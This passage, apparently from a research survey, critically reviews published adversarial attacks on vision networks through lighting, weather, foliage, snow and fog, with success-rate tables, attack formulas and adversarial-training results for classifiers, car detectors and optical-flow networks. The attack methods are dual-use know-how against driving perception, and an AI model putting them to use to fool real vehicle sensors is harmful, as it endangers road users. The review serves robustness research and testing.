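### Success rates, other networks and other viewpoints

Liu and colleagues tested the attack with no limit on the change in lighting. They rendered 75 detailed 3D models with varied viewpoints, fields of view and backgrounds, and kept 10,000 renderings that ResNet-101 classified correctly. The attack fooled the network every time.

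A 100% success rate is less impressive when the attacker can change the light in any way, including nearly switching it off. Liu and colleagues rely on the fact that people recognise objects under very different lighting, but they report no test of whether human viewers could still recognise the objects under the attack's lighting.

Their second test is more informative because it limits the change in each harmonic weight to 0.1. They compared the gradient search with random changes within the same limit. The search fooled the classifier more often, so unfamiliar lighting alone does not explain the errors. The limit is not especially tight, though. By the brightness formula, changing only the band 0 weight by 0.1 changes the pixel values of a white surface by about 0.09, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is nearly three times the common pixel limit of 8 out of 255, and changes in the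 other weights can add to it.

They also tested four other classifiers on 5,000 of the images that had fooled ResNet-101. AlexNet misclassified 81.2% of them, SqueezeNet 78.6%, VGG 65.0% and DenseNet 43.5%.

These figures probably overstate how well the attack transfers. Liu and colleagues selected renderings that ResNet-101 recognised in the original light, but they do not report how many of these the other networks already got wrong. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, and DenseNet is the most accurate. The error rates follow this pattern both here and for attacks that deformed the objects instead, as you would expect if each figure included errors the networks would have made anyway.

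To test the attack on new viewpoints, Liu and colleagues sampled 500 views of a given shape that ResNet-101 classified correctly, so the error rate before the attack was zero. Light computed from a single view caused errors in 29.4% of unseen views, and light computed from five views caused errors in 64.2%. Shape deformations computed from one and five views caused errors in 0.6% and 3.6%.

The gap makes sense because a dent designed for one camera may be hidden or look different from another, while the light reaches the whole object. Lighting failures may therefore also be more serious for a moving vehicle, since an error that depends on one exact viewpoint may disappear in the next video frame, while one caused by the light could last for much of the approach. It is unclear how far this holds outside the renderer, because real surfaces also have highlights that move with the camera.

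### Five hundred photographs of oranges

Liu and colleagues went on to test whether training with adversarial light helps a network to recognise real objects. They used WideResNet, a classifier, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one of which is oranges. They trained it in three ways:

- on the CIFAR-100 photographs alone
- on the photographs plus 100 renderings of oranges under random light
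- on the photographs plus 100 renderings of oranges under adversarial light

The renderings changed with every pass through the training data. The search for adversarial lighting used the network's current weights, so it had to find more extreme lighting as the network improved.

Liu and colleagues tested the networks on 500 photographs of real oranges, taken in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on the fruit. They averaged the results of five networks for each kind of training. Accuracy was 4.6% with ordinary training, 40.4% with random lighting added and 65.8% with adversarial lighting added. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the normal CIFAR-100 test.

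The rise from 4.6% to 40.4% could reflect the extra images as well as their lighting, because all the added images were of oranges. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs of oranges. With 100 new renderings added in each of 150 passes, a network could also be trained on up to 15,000 different renderings of oranges, all against plain grey, black or white backgrounds. Liu and colleagues would have needed a fourth network, trained on oranges rendered in ordinary light, to separate these effects.

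The comparison between random and adversarial lighting is fairer because both networks were trained on the same number of rendered oranges. The 25.4-point difference suggests that searching for adversarial lighting produced more useful training images than changing the lighting at random.

Still, a test with one object class shows very little. A network that classified every round object in strange light as an orange would get all 500 photographs right. The normal CIFAR-100 score wouldn't reveal this flaw, because few of its images have such lighting. Photographs of apples and sweet peppers under the same projector would have been a simple check, as both are CIFAR-100 classes. An orange is also easy for this renderer because it is round and nearly uniform in colour. The test doesn't show whether the method would work for cars, whose paint and windows reflect their surroundings.

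### Lighting attacks that must stay hard to see

Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether a change in the physical scene could fool a network while remaining almost invisible, so they limited the change in each pixel to 18, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That would be about 0.07 of the full range, far less than in Liu and colleagues' comparison with pixel attacks.

Zeng and colleagues rendered objects from 55 classes in ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and retrained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on the renderings. Their renderer was a trained network that took as input the direction each visible point faces, the material, and an environment map. An environment map is an image of the surroundings that stores the light intensity from each direction. They ran iterative FGSM for up to 120 steps. They also attacked a network that answers questions about rendered scenes, such as how many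 objects of a certain kind a scene contains.

The table gives their success rates in per cent:

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.3 |
| Surface directions | 89.3 | 88.4 | 83.7 |
| Light | 29.6 | 14.2 | 48.7 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Surface directions, light and material | 94.4 | 94.9 | 90.7 |

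The lighting attacks failed more often than they succeeded. They also needed changes about five times as large as the pixel attacks did, measured by the root-mean-square difference between the images.

Two choices by Zeng and colleagues made the attacks harder. For each class, they selected the correctly classified images in which ResNet-34 had the most confidence, which may also help explain why ResNet-34 was more resistant than AlexNet. They also clipped any pixel that an update pushed past the limit. The clipped image no longer matched the lighting that the search had computed, so the attack could lose some of its effect.

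Zeng and colleagues conclude that physical parameters are harder to attack than pixels because one parameter changes many pixels at once. Their results for surface directions support this explanation. When the attacker could set the direction separately for every pixel, even if no solid object had such a surface, the attack succeeded about as often as a pixel attack. So light is hard to use in an attack because each change affects large parts of the object together, not merely because it has a physical meaning.

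Zeng and colleagues also took images that pixel attacks had already altered and searched for a combination of light, material and surface directions that would reproduce each one. Given the rendered results, AlexNet repeated its wrong answer in only 8 cases and returned to the correct one in the vast majority. They suggest that reconstructing a scene, rendering it again and classifying the new image could serve as a defence. This would not stop an attack that changed the lighting itself, because the reconstruction would include that change.

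A further experiment used Blender, a 3D graphics program that gives more realistic images but no gradients. The attacker controlled 14 parameters. Five set the strength of the lights and the position of a lamp, and the rest set the object's colour, position and rotation. The search used finite differences and the same maximum number of steps as the pixel attack. It succeeded on 14 of 102 images against AlexNet and 6 of 102 against ResNet-34, while the pixel attack succeeded on 99 and all 102, respectively. The result fits the general pattern, but it doesn't show what lighting could do alone. Zeng and colleagues expect that a better search method would find more failures.

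### Why lighting had no effect in Redner

Jain and colleagues included lighting among the parameters they could change in Redner, along with camera pose and object shape. They report in a single sentence that changing the lighting did not affect the classifier's accuracy, and they leave it out of their tables. The settings they list cover pose and shape but not lighting, so a reader can't tell how many lighting parameters they used or how much the attack changed them.

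The null result may be due to having too few free lighting parameters. If the attack could only make a lamp brighter or dimmer, for example, all parts of the image would change together, and classifiers are usually robust to that. Liu and colleagues' difficulty with the three-parameter sky also suggests this explanation, but none of the three papers tests it.

Zeng and colleagues' results show that the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. Their environment map had a separate value for each direction, yet most of their lighting attacks failed under the pixel limit. For matt objects, the number of stored values is misleading because the surface averages the incoming light. Even thousands of separately controlled directions give the attacker little more than the nine useful weights per colour. The number of independent changes the light can make in the image, and how large those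 changes may be, probably matter more.

The classifiers also differed. Liu and colleagues attacked a network trained on photographs to recognise 1,000 classes. Many of these classes were similar, such as "T-shirt" and "sweatshirt", so even a small loss of confidence could change the network's answer. The renderings were also somewhat unlike its training images, even before the attack. Zeng and colleagues used 55 classes and retrained their networks on renderings. Jain and colleagues used only 12 classes, such as aeroplane, bench and helmet, and retrained the last layer of their network on 12,843 rendered images. The attacks were less successful against classifiers with fewer classes, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that this may be a coincidence.

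A direct test would repeat the attack on one network and one set of objects with 3, 27 and 147 lighting parameters, under the same limit on pixel change. If success rose sharply from 3 to 27 but barely from 27 to 147, the useful harmonic weights would likely explain the difference. If all three attacks failed on a classifier with 12 classes and succeeded on one with 1,000, the choice of classes would matter more.

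## Weather and foliage attacks on a car detector

In the first version of their paper, from October 2019, Jain and colleagues introduce semantic attacks with the example of an attacker who makes an image's background cloudier to fool a network. Their experiment on street scenes gave the attacker one control for weather and another for foliage. Neither had much effect on the car detector when used alone. The large drop in the detector's score came from moving, turning and reshaping the cars.

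### How the attack edits a street image

The images came from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes that stands in for KITTI, a dataset of real driving recordings. It has 21,260 images of five virtual worlds, each rendered under ten conditions. Jain and colleagues worked from the finished images, not the 3D worlds behind them. They estimated the scene in each image and rendered it again using 3D-SDN (3D scene de-rendering networks), a system that Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics*.

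3D-SDN contains three de-renderers:

- The semantic de-renderer assigns each pixel to a class, such as road, sky or trees.
- The geometric de-renderer finds the cars and vans and describes each one in 3D. It picks the best match from eight vehicle models, deforms that model to fit, and estimates the vehicle's size, position and orientation.
- The textural de-renderer summarises the appearance of each vehicle, and of each background class, in a texture code of five numbers.

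To re-render the scene, 3D-SDN first uses the Neural Mesh Renderer to turn the vehicle models into outlines and surface directions. A generative network then combines these with the class map and the texture codes to generate the whole image. Yao and colleagues trained this network to reproduce the original images and to fool a second network that was learning to tell generated images from originals.

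The five numbers in a texture code have no fixed meaning. During training, the textural de-renderer and the generator learned to use whatever values helped rebuild the images. Yao and colleagues kept the codes short because the de-renderer tended to store a vehicle's pose in them as well as its texture.

Jain and colleagues attacked SqueezeDet, a small, fast detector designed for self-driving cars. Its loss has three terms, which measure errors in the boxes, the confidence scores and the classes. They targeted only the confidence term, using six steps of iterative FGSM.

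### What "weather" and "foliage" change

Jain and colleagues' "weather" parameter covers the weather and the time of day, while "foliage" covers the plants and other scenery around the road. Both parameters are learned texture codes for the background. The attacker changes a few numbers in these codes, and the generator produces a different sky or different trees without simulating clouds, raindrops or leaves.

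In 3D-SDN, each car has its own texture code, which the attacker changes through a separate parameter called "colour". This limits what the weather and foliage parameters can do to a car. A weather attack can repaint the sky and leave the cars almost as they were. Real fog between the camera and a car reduces the car's contrast, and a real overcast sky changes the light on its paint.

The foliage parameter has a similar limit. As long as the class map stays fixed, the trees keep their outlines, so their leaves can change colour or texture, but a branch can't grow across a car and hide it.

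The new skies were probably also familiar to the detector. The generator was trained on Virtual KITTI images. Because rendering adds artefacts of its own, Jain and colleagues had also retrained SqueezeDet on Virtual KITTI images that 3D-SDN had re-rendered without changes. An attack that stays close to what the generator learned will therefore mostly produce backgrounds like those in the detector's training set.

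### One parameter at a time

Jain and colleagues first attacked each parameter separately, with 50 images per setting. Without an attack, the detector had an mAP of 99.4 and a recall of 100%. The third column shows the furthest each parameter could move, calculated as six times their step size.

| Parameter | What changes | Largest total change | mAP after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Texture codes of the cars | 0.30 | 99.5 |
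| Weather | Weather and time of day | 1.50 | 98.8 |
| Foliage | Plants and scenery | 0.60 | 99.7 |
| Translation | Position of the cars | 0.06 | 99.2 |
| Rotation | Orientation of the cars | 0.06 | 98.2 |
| Mesh | 3D shape of the cars | 0.15 | 98.7 |

The weather attack lowered mAP by 0.6 points, and the foliage attack raised it by 0.3. Two of the six attacks slightly raised the detector's score, so differences this small on 50 images probably mean very little. Recall stayed at 100% for every parameter except mesh, where it fell to 98.7%.

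Weather had the largest range of the six, but the ranges have no common unit, so this doesn't show that weather was the strongest test. The result also covers only weather changes that Jain and colleagues' three viewers found acceptable. If the generator's images became implausible before the sky was really dark, the attack couldn't make the scene any darker. A better renderer might have allowed a darker scene that still looked natural.

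The geometric parameters also had little effect on their own. Rotation did the most harm, with a drop of only 1.2 points, possibly because 3D-SDN gives the generator a car's orientation as one of 24 bins, each 15 degrees wide. In Yao and colleagues' original design, a small turn usually stays within one bin, so only the car's outline and surface directions change. Jain and colleagues replaced several operations to make the system differentiable, but they don't say whether the binning was one of them.

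### The damage came from geometry

Changing several geometric parameters together had a much larger effect:

| Parameters changed | mAP after attack | Loss from 99.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation and mesh | 98.7 | 0.7 |
| Translation and rotation | 82.0 | 17.4 |
| Translation and mesh | 80.8 | 18.6 |
| Translation, rotation and mesh | 65.9 | 33.5 |

Translation alone caused a drop of 0.2 points and rotation alone a drop of 1.2, but together they caused a drop of 17.4. All the harmful combinations included translation. Combining rotation and mesh did no more harm than mesh alone.

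Jain and colleagues suggest that moving and turning the cars creates views that are rare in datasets. They add that deformed cars are common at the scene of an accident, where a detector has to recognise them. But rare views don't explain why turning and deforming the cars had so little effect when the cars stayed in place.

Part of the loss could come from the scoring, because Jain and colleagues kept the original boxes as the correct answers. Suppose a detection must overlap the original box by 70% to count. Moving a car might reduce the overlap to 80% and deforming it might reduce it to 85%, so the detection would still count after either change alone. Both changes together might reduce the overlap to 65%, and the detection would count as wrong even if its box fit the altered car perfectly. However, recall stayed at 100% for all four combinations, so this explanation works only if they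 calculated recall with a looser overlap rule than mAP.

A test in a later version of the paper makes the scoring explanation less likely. Jain and colleagues gave the images computed against SqueezeDet to another detector, YOLOv3, which they had trained on KITTI. Outdated boxes should hurt any detector that locates the altered cars accurately, but YOLOv3's mAP fell only from 91.28 to 87.50. If the two detectors were scored in the same way, most of SqueezeDet's loss was probably due to its own errors.

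False detections may account for some of those errors. The attack increased the error in SqueezeDet's confidence scores, which can happen if the detector becomes confident about patches of empty background. In one attacked image that Jain and colleagues show, SqueezeDet detects pedestrians where there are none.

They tried all 57 combinations of two or more parameters but published only the four in the table. They left out most of the others because these did not lower performance much. Weather, foliage or both appear in 46 of the 57, including many that also change the cars' geometry. Of the unpublished combinations, 21 contain translation together with rotation or mesh, plus at least one of colour, weather and foliage. These 21 should normally lower performance about as much as the same geometric changes alone. If they did not, the additional parameters weakened the attack, which would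 be worth reporting. Otherwise, the missing scores would show whether changing the sky makes a moved car harder to detect.

### A larger test with a lower baseline

Jain and colleagues then ran the strongest combination (translation, rotation and mesh) on 882 images. The attack lowered mAP from 85.95 to 57.78, while recall went from 93.63% to 93.17%.

Even before the attack, mAP was more than 13 points lower than on the 50 images. Jain and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the simplest explanation is that the 50 images were easier. Virtual KITTI consists of video sequences, so a small sample may contain many similar frames, with few distant or partly hidden cars. Elsewhere in the paper they give the unattacked score as 86.17, but this discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

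The detector kept 66% of its original mAP on the 50 images and 67% on the 882, so the geometric attack's effect was not due to an unlucky small sample.

For weather and foliage, Jain and colleagues report results only on the 50 images, where the detector was almost perfect. After a moderate change of background, the detector will probably still find a car that it recognises easily, but it might miss a distant car that it barely recognises. The larger set probably had more of these distant cars. The published results therefore can't rule out a weather effect on difficult images.

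### Pixel attacks and retraining

The pixel attack on the same detector reduced mAP to 0.05 and recall to 2.9%.

They also retrained SqueezeDet to see whether it could learn to resist the geometric attack. In one experiment they trained it for 24,000 iterations on 4,792 ordinary images and 1,547 attacked ones. In another they continued training the original detector for 6,000 iterations on the 1,547 attacked images alone. They repeated both experiments with pixel-attacked images. The table gives the resulting mAP:

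| Training images | Scenes with altered cars | Unaltered scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary only | 57.78 | 86.17 |
| Ordinary and scene-attacked | 72.76 | 84.73 |
| Further training on scene-attacked only | 72.63 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary and pixel-attacked | 56.7 | not given |
| Further training on pixel-attacked only | 55.35 | not given |

Training on scene attacks recovered 15 of the 28 points the detector lost. The mixed training set was the better choice because it lowered the detector's score on unaltered scenes by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 points for further training on attacked images alone. Training on pixel attacks did not protect the detector against altered cars.

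The later version of the paper gives the gain as 7 points instead of 15. It compares the retrained detector's 72.76 with the 65.9 from the 50-image test, although the 72.76 comes from the larger test.

The 15-point gain doesn't show that the gradient search was necessary, because Jain and colleagues did not retrain the detector on cars moved and deformed at random. They compared against random changes only in their single-object experiments. The added variety in the cars' positions and shapes might have been enough. They also report no new attack on the retrained detector, so its remaining weaknesses may be just as serious. The attacks used to make the training images changed only the cars' geometry, so the experiment doesn't test training against weather.

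Finally, Jain and colleagues trained the detector on both kinds of attack, one after the other. When scene attacks came last, it scored 73.8 on altered cars but 7.65 on pixel attacks. When pixel attacks came last, it scored 65.7 on altered cars and 75.15 on pixel attacks. They explain this with a theory about how the two kinds of image relate to the distribution of natural images. A simpler explanation is that the second round of training overwrote much of what the detector had learned in the first. Mixing both kinds of attack in a single round would test this, but they report no such experiment.

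### Six steps against one detector

The search took only six fixed-size steps from one starting point per image, so it could easily miss a harmful scene. Jain and colleagues note that they did not test many settings because generating attacks with 3D-SDN took so long. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no harmful sky exists, even among the skies the generator can produce.

SqueezeDet dates from 2016, and the small loss for YOLOv3 suggests that many of the failures were specific to SqueezeDet. The geometry results may therefore not generalise well to current detectors. The null results for weather are also hard to generalise, because the renderer changes the sky without putting rain or fog in front of the cars.

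### When weather and leaves get in the way

Later experiments in simulators change what lies between the camera and the object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five detectors on stop signs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR, all trained on ordinary photographs rather than simulator images.

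Vassilev and colleagues varied the weather and the height of the sun and averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present. Fog and a low sun did the most harm. Objects that partly covered the sign, such as a tree, made the detectors less reliable, and bad weather lowered performance further. The effects grew with distance.

Distance matters because the car needs time to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

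sr/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At about 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain can therefore make a detector unsafe even if it doesn't change the image at all, because the detector has to recognise the sign from twice as far away. An mAP score does not include this effect.

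Low light also mattered in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which compares detection in clear, foggy, rainy and night-time driving images. Detection was least stable at night. In fog, the detector found fewer objects but still recognised large vehicles.

The clearest measurement of foliage's effect comes from *OrchardBench* (2026), a simulator for fruit-picking robots in which the user can make the leaves denser while everything else stays the same. As the density setting rose from 0 to 1.5, the precision of apple detection fell from 0.98 to 0.81, because leaf clutter produced more false detections. Apples among leaves are a harder case than cars beside trees, so the size of the drop won't carry over to traffic. But the result shows an effect that Jain and colleagues' foliage parameter could not produce.

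An attack can also use a single leaf. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) places natural leaves on traffic signs and varies their size, colour and rotation. Anyone who noticed the leaf would probably assume it had fallen there.

### Searching for harmful conditions without gradients

Vassilev and colleagues tested conditions they had chosen and did not search for the worst one. Testing every combination soon takes a long time. Ten levels each of cloud, rain, fog and sun height make 10,000 combinations, which would take almost a week at one minute each. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next test may need only a few hundred runs.

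*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) uses such a search to find harmful lighting for robots that follow spoken or written instructions using camera images. The search uses Bayesian optimisation. The first 50 of its 300 trials are random. In the other 250, the algorithm compares the most harmful settings so far with the rest and proposes new settings that resemble the harmful ones. The search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card, depending on the tasks. The tasks were indoors, but the same method could search over the weather in a driving simulator.

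Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) had already built such a search for CARLA in *ANTI-CARLA*. It looks for combinations of bad weather, such as heavy rain, and sensor faults, such as a partly covered camera. They tested Learning By Cheating, a driving system that had scored 100% on CARLA's standard benchmark, and found a range of failures. Because the search could also block the camera, the overall result doesn't show how much harm the weather would have done alone.

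In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved trees, bins, benches and other roadside objects in a simulator to make Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, break traffic laws. Their search scored each run by how close the car came to breaking a law and kept the changes that brought it closer. To keep the streets realistic, they turned official guidelines into rules for the search, such as placing large trees at least 2.5 metres from certain entrances and drains.

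Apollo broke 15 of the 24 testable laws. In most cases it hesitated or failed to move off, but in one scene an arrangement of bins led it to mistake a red light for green. The total combines trees with other objects, so it isn't a success rate for foliage. The rules for scenes are still a useful alternative to step sizes chosen by eye, because anyone can check whether a scene follows them.

Other recent test systems use weather only as a fixed background. *ALLUDE* (2026) supports current detectors such as YOLOv11 and offers nine preset conditions: clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog. It searches over an object's texture and uses the presets to test whether that texture still works in other weather. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for dangerous traffic situations and repeats some of its tests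 in one bad-weather setting.

None of these experiments applies Jain and colleagues' original idea of searching over the sky or the vegetation alone to a current car detector. Such a search would be fairly easy in a simulator, but the result could depend on the simulator. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) tested the driving system InterFuser in the same foggy scenarios in two simulators, CARLA and AutoSVT, with visibility set to 50 metres. InterFuser passed 76.3% of the tests in CARLA but 50% in AutoSVT. The paper attributes the difference to CARLA's failure to model how fog affects lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A search in CARLA would therefore miss some of the fog failures that AutoSVT can produce, however many trials it ran.

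## Snow, rain and fog added to existing images

Before a driving simulator can test a network in fog, somebody has to build the street. An attacker can avoid most of that work by adding rendered snow, rain or fog to an existing photograph or video, leaving the cars, roads and trees as the camera recorded them.

Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) used this approach in *Distracting Downpour* to attack optical flow networks. These networks compare two consecutive video frames and estimate how far the content of each pixel has moved. *Distracting Downpour* is the only one of the 24 attack papers surveyed by Hull and colleagues that targets motion estimation.

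### Drawing snow into two frames

The renderer scatters 3,000 particles at random through the part of the scene that the camera sees in either frame. Each particle is a small grey picture of a flake. The renderer shrinks it with distance and blurs it if it is out of focus. Between the two frames the flake falls and the camera may also move, so its positions in the two images are

p₁ = P(p + δ₁)

p₂ = P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂).

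Here p is the flake's starting point in 3D, m is its fall, T is the camera's movement and P is the projection from the 3D scene onto the image. The attacker adds δ₁, which shifts the flake in both frames, and δ₂, which shifts it only in the later frame.

Rain uses the same method, except that the renderer replaces each drop with 20 fainter copies along its path to imitate motion blur. Fog consists of 60 large, faint clouds that stay fixed in the scene.

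A flake behind a wall should be invisible, which brings back the problem of hidden surfaces. For each pixel, the renderer compares the flake's depth d with the scene's depth D and multiplies the flake's opacity by

V = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − D))).

The visibility V is close to 1 in front of the surface and close to 0 behind it, and β sets how sharply it changes. A flake 0.01 units in front of a wall has a visibility of 0.92 if β is 250 but 0.57 if β is 30. Schmalfuss and colleagues use 250 for plain rendering and 30 when they need derivatives. The gentler curve gives a useful gradient near the surface, which the search can follow to bring a hidden flake into view by moving it slightly forward.

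### What the search changes

For every flake, the attacker controls both shifts as well as the colour and transparency. With 3,000 flakes, the attacker can adjust at least 24,000 numbers, compared with three in the sky model that Liu and colleagues tried. Each flake also affects only a small patch of the image. Snow therefore gives the attacker much of the local control that makes pixel attacks strong and that lighting lacks.

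The goal is to make the network report that nothing in the scene is moving. The search minimises

AEE(f′, 0) + α × (average of ‖δ₁‖²/d₁ + ‖δ₂‖²/d₂ over all flakes),

where f′ is the network's estimate for the snowy frames, and d₁ and d₂ are the flake's depths in the two frames. AEE, the average endpoint error, is the average distance in pixels between two motion estimates, in this case f′ and an estimate of zero everywhere. The second term discourages large shifts, but less so for distant flakes, whose movements look smaller in the image. Schmalfuss and colleagues set α to 1,000 and ran 750 steps. They warn that attacking the whole test set of Sintel, their main dataset, can take several days on one A100 graphics card.

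### Random and optimised snow

Sintel is an animated film that researchers use to test optical flow. Schmalfuss and colleagues added snow to it and measured how far each network's estimate moved, again as an average in pixels. They compared each estimate with the network's own estimate without snow, not with the true motion. The last column shows results for PCFA, a pixel attack that they describe as the strongest on optical flow at the time.

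| Network | Random snow | Optimised snow | Pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Optimising the snow roughly doubled its effect on RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, the most accurate of the six networks. It increased the effect by only 41% to 58% on the other three, which random snow had already disturbed badly. The random column is the better guide to an ordinary snowy day, because real snow does not fall in patterns optimised against a particular network. The optimised column gives an idea of how strong the effect could be on an unlucky pair of frames.

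One objection to this measure is that snowflakes really do move, so a network that correctly estimates their motion is scored as if the snow had damaged its estimate. *RobustSpring* (2025), a later benchmark from a team that again included Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, found that leaving out the pixels that showed particles lowered the score by at most 25% for snow and 5% for rain. Most of the change was therefore in the background, where the true motion had stayed the same. The same is probably true of *Distracting Downpour*, although the scenes differ.

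The search probably also missed the most damaging snow. In a test with grey particles on 115 pairs of frames, changing only colour and transparency did slightly more damage to three of the networks than changing everything at once. A search over everything could have kept the positions fixed and done at least as much damage.

Fog was a much weaker attack than snow. On the same 115 pairs, optimised fog moved the estimates of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer by less than one pixel, while optimised snow moved them by 7 to 11 pixels. The fog is made of 60 soft clouds, which give the attacker far fewer controls than 3,000 bright snowflakes and create few sharp edges that a network could mistake for motion.

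### Does resistance to pixel attacks help?

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that networks which resist pixel attacks are particularly vulnerable to weather. With only six networks tested, it is safer to conclude that resistance to pixel attacks doesn't predict resistance to snow. FlowNet2 fits the paper's conclusion, and FlowFormer shows the reverse pattern, doing worst under the pixel attack and best under snow. But SpyNet resisted the pixel attack best and did about as well under optimised snow as RAFT and GMA, and FlowNetCRobust, whose design is meant to resist adversarial patches, did badly in both tests.

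Their explanation of why the accurate networks did well is more convincing. These networks produce detailed estimates, so they can assign a flake's motion to the flake itself, while the less accurate ones spread it over the surrounding area.

Training with random snow made RAFT much less sensitive to snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained it with snow in half of the frames from one version of Sintel. The change in its predicted flow fell from 4.19 to 0.91 pixels under random snow, and from 9.93 to 3.76 under newly optimised snow. Optimised rain also did less harm (5.96 instead of 8.02), but fog did slightly more. RAFT also became slightly more accurate on ordinary frames. Liu and colleagues compared random with adversarial lighting for training, but *Distracting Downpour* has no such comparison for snow, so it is unclear whether training with optimised snow, which takes more computation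 to produce, would work better than training with random snow.

### Depth and camera motion

To place the particles, the renderer needs the depth of every pixel, the camera's position in both frames and its projection. Sintel supplies all of this because it is computer-generated. For the real recordings in KITTI, Schmalfuss and colleagues had to fill gaps in the depth maps and estimate the camera's motion from the static parts of the scene.

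The KITTI results cover only random weather. Snow changed RAFT's estimate by 3.08 pixels and FlowFormer's by 4.21, so FlowFormer's lead on Sintel did not hold on real recordings. Fog harmed every network except RAFT and GMA more than it had on Sintel, possibly because KITTI's streets extend further into the distance, so fog obscures more of the scene.

Fog shows most clearly why depth matters. According to Koschmieder's law, the standard physical model, a pixel's colour in fog is

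I = J e^(−βD) + A(1 − e^(−βD)),

where J is its colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, D is the distance to the object and β is now the density of the fog. Suppose that visibility means the distance at which 5% of an object's own light still gets through. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. With a visibility of 50 metres, it keeps only 5%. Without D, there is no way to make the fog thicker in front of distant objects.

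Even with perfect depth data, the particle renderer leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so the road stays dry, no snow settles on the cars, and a sunny street keeps its sharp shadows. Schmalfuss and colleagues note that many KITTI scenes are bright and that snow or rain is uncommon in bright sunshine.

### Fog and snow for any photograph

Most image datasets have no depth maps, and a single photograph has no second frame. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore drew fog and snow as flat patterns on top of the image. These attacks belong to ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests classifiers against attacks they did not meet in training. In the notation of its later version, an attack has the form

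x′ = A(x, δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where A is a differentiable function that draws the pattern and δ is the list of numbers that control it. The limit applies to these numbers, not to the change in the pixels.

The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a common way to generate cloudy textures. It starts with values at the corners of a grid and repeatedly fills in the points between them. Each new value is the average of its neighbours plus a random amount that shrinks as the grid gets finer. The attack optimises the parameters of this process to make the classifier fail. The snow attack places flakes at random and optimises their brightness and direction.

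A fog pattern can be added to any photograph, but the result looks less like real weather because the fog's thickness doesn't depend on distance. Thick fog can cover a dog's face while the hills behind it stay clear.

Kang and colleagues score networks with UAR, which is a network's total accuracy at six attack strengths, divided by the total for networks trained against that same attack and multiplied by 100. ResNet-50 scored 15.8 for fog and 11.9 for snow. They don't report plain accuracy for ordinary networks under fog, but reversing the calculation with their published reference values gives ResNet-50 an average accuracy of about 12% under fog and 8% under snow. Without an attack, ResNet-50 was right on 94.2% of the images, which came from 100 classes.

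The reference values also show how much training can help. The best networks trained against fog scored 85.8% at the weakest setting and 64.7% at the strongest. Those trained against snow scored 84.0% and 41.2%. Training against pixel attacks with a limit on the sum of squared changes substantially improved resistance to every attack in the benchmark except fog. This may be because fog changes broad areas smoothly, while pixel attacks consist mostly of fine detail.

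### Snow that behaves like a pixel attack

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first posted in 2019, and added much newer classifiers. They kept snow as one of eight core attacks but moved fog to a list of extras that do not count towards the main score. The table gives the accuracy of some of their classifiers on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, in per cent:

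| Classifier | No attack | Optimised snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel attacks | 54.5 | 15.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against pixel attacks | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 14.2 |

Training against pixel attacks clearly helped here. This doesn't contradict *Distracting Downpour*, because most of the flow networks tested there resisted pixel attacks without being trained to. The snow in the rewritten benchmark is also closer to pixel noise than that paper's snow, because the attacker sets the brightness of individual flakes and doesn't have to keep them consistent across two frames.

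A separate test on 1,000 images supports the view that the snow did its damage mainly through its pattern, not by how much of the picture it hid. ResNet-50 classified 75.2% of the images correctly without snow, 74.8% with random snow and 3.1% with optimised snow. The gap overstates the effect of optimisation if the random snow was lighter than the limit allowed, but Kang and colleagues had already observed that optimised flakes became fainter than random ones and still did more harm. In a study with four human raters per image, the majority chose the right class for 90.0% of the snowy images and 95.4% of the clean ones.

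The snow also transferred fairly well. Snowy images computed against ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of three other classifiers by 17 to 23 percentage points, while a pixel attack lowered it by less than 8. An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights may therefore prefer snow if a visible change is acceptable.

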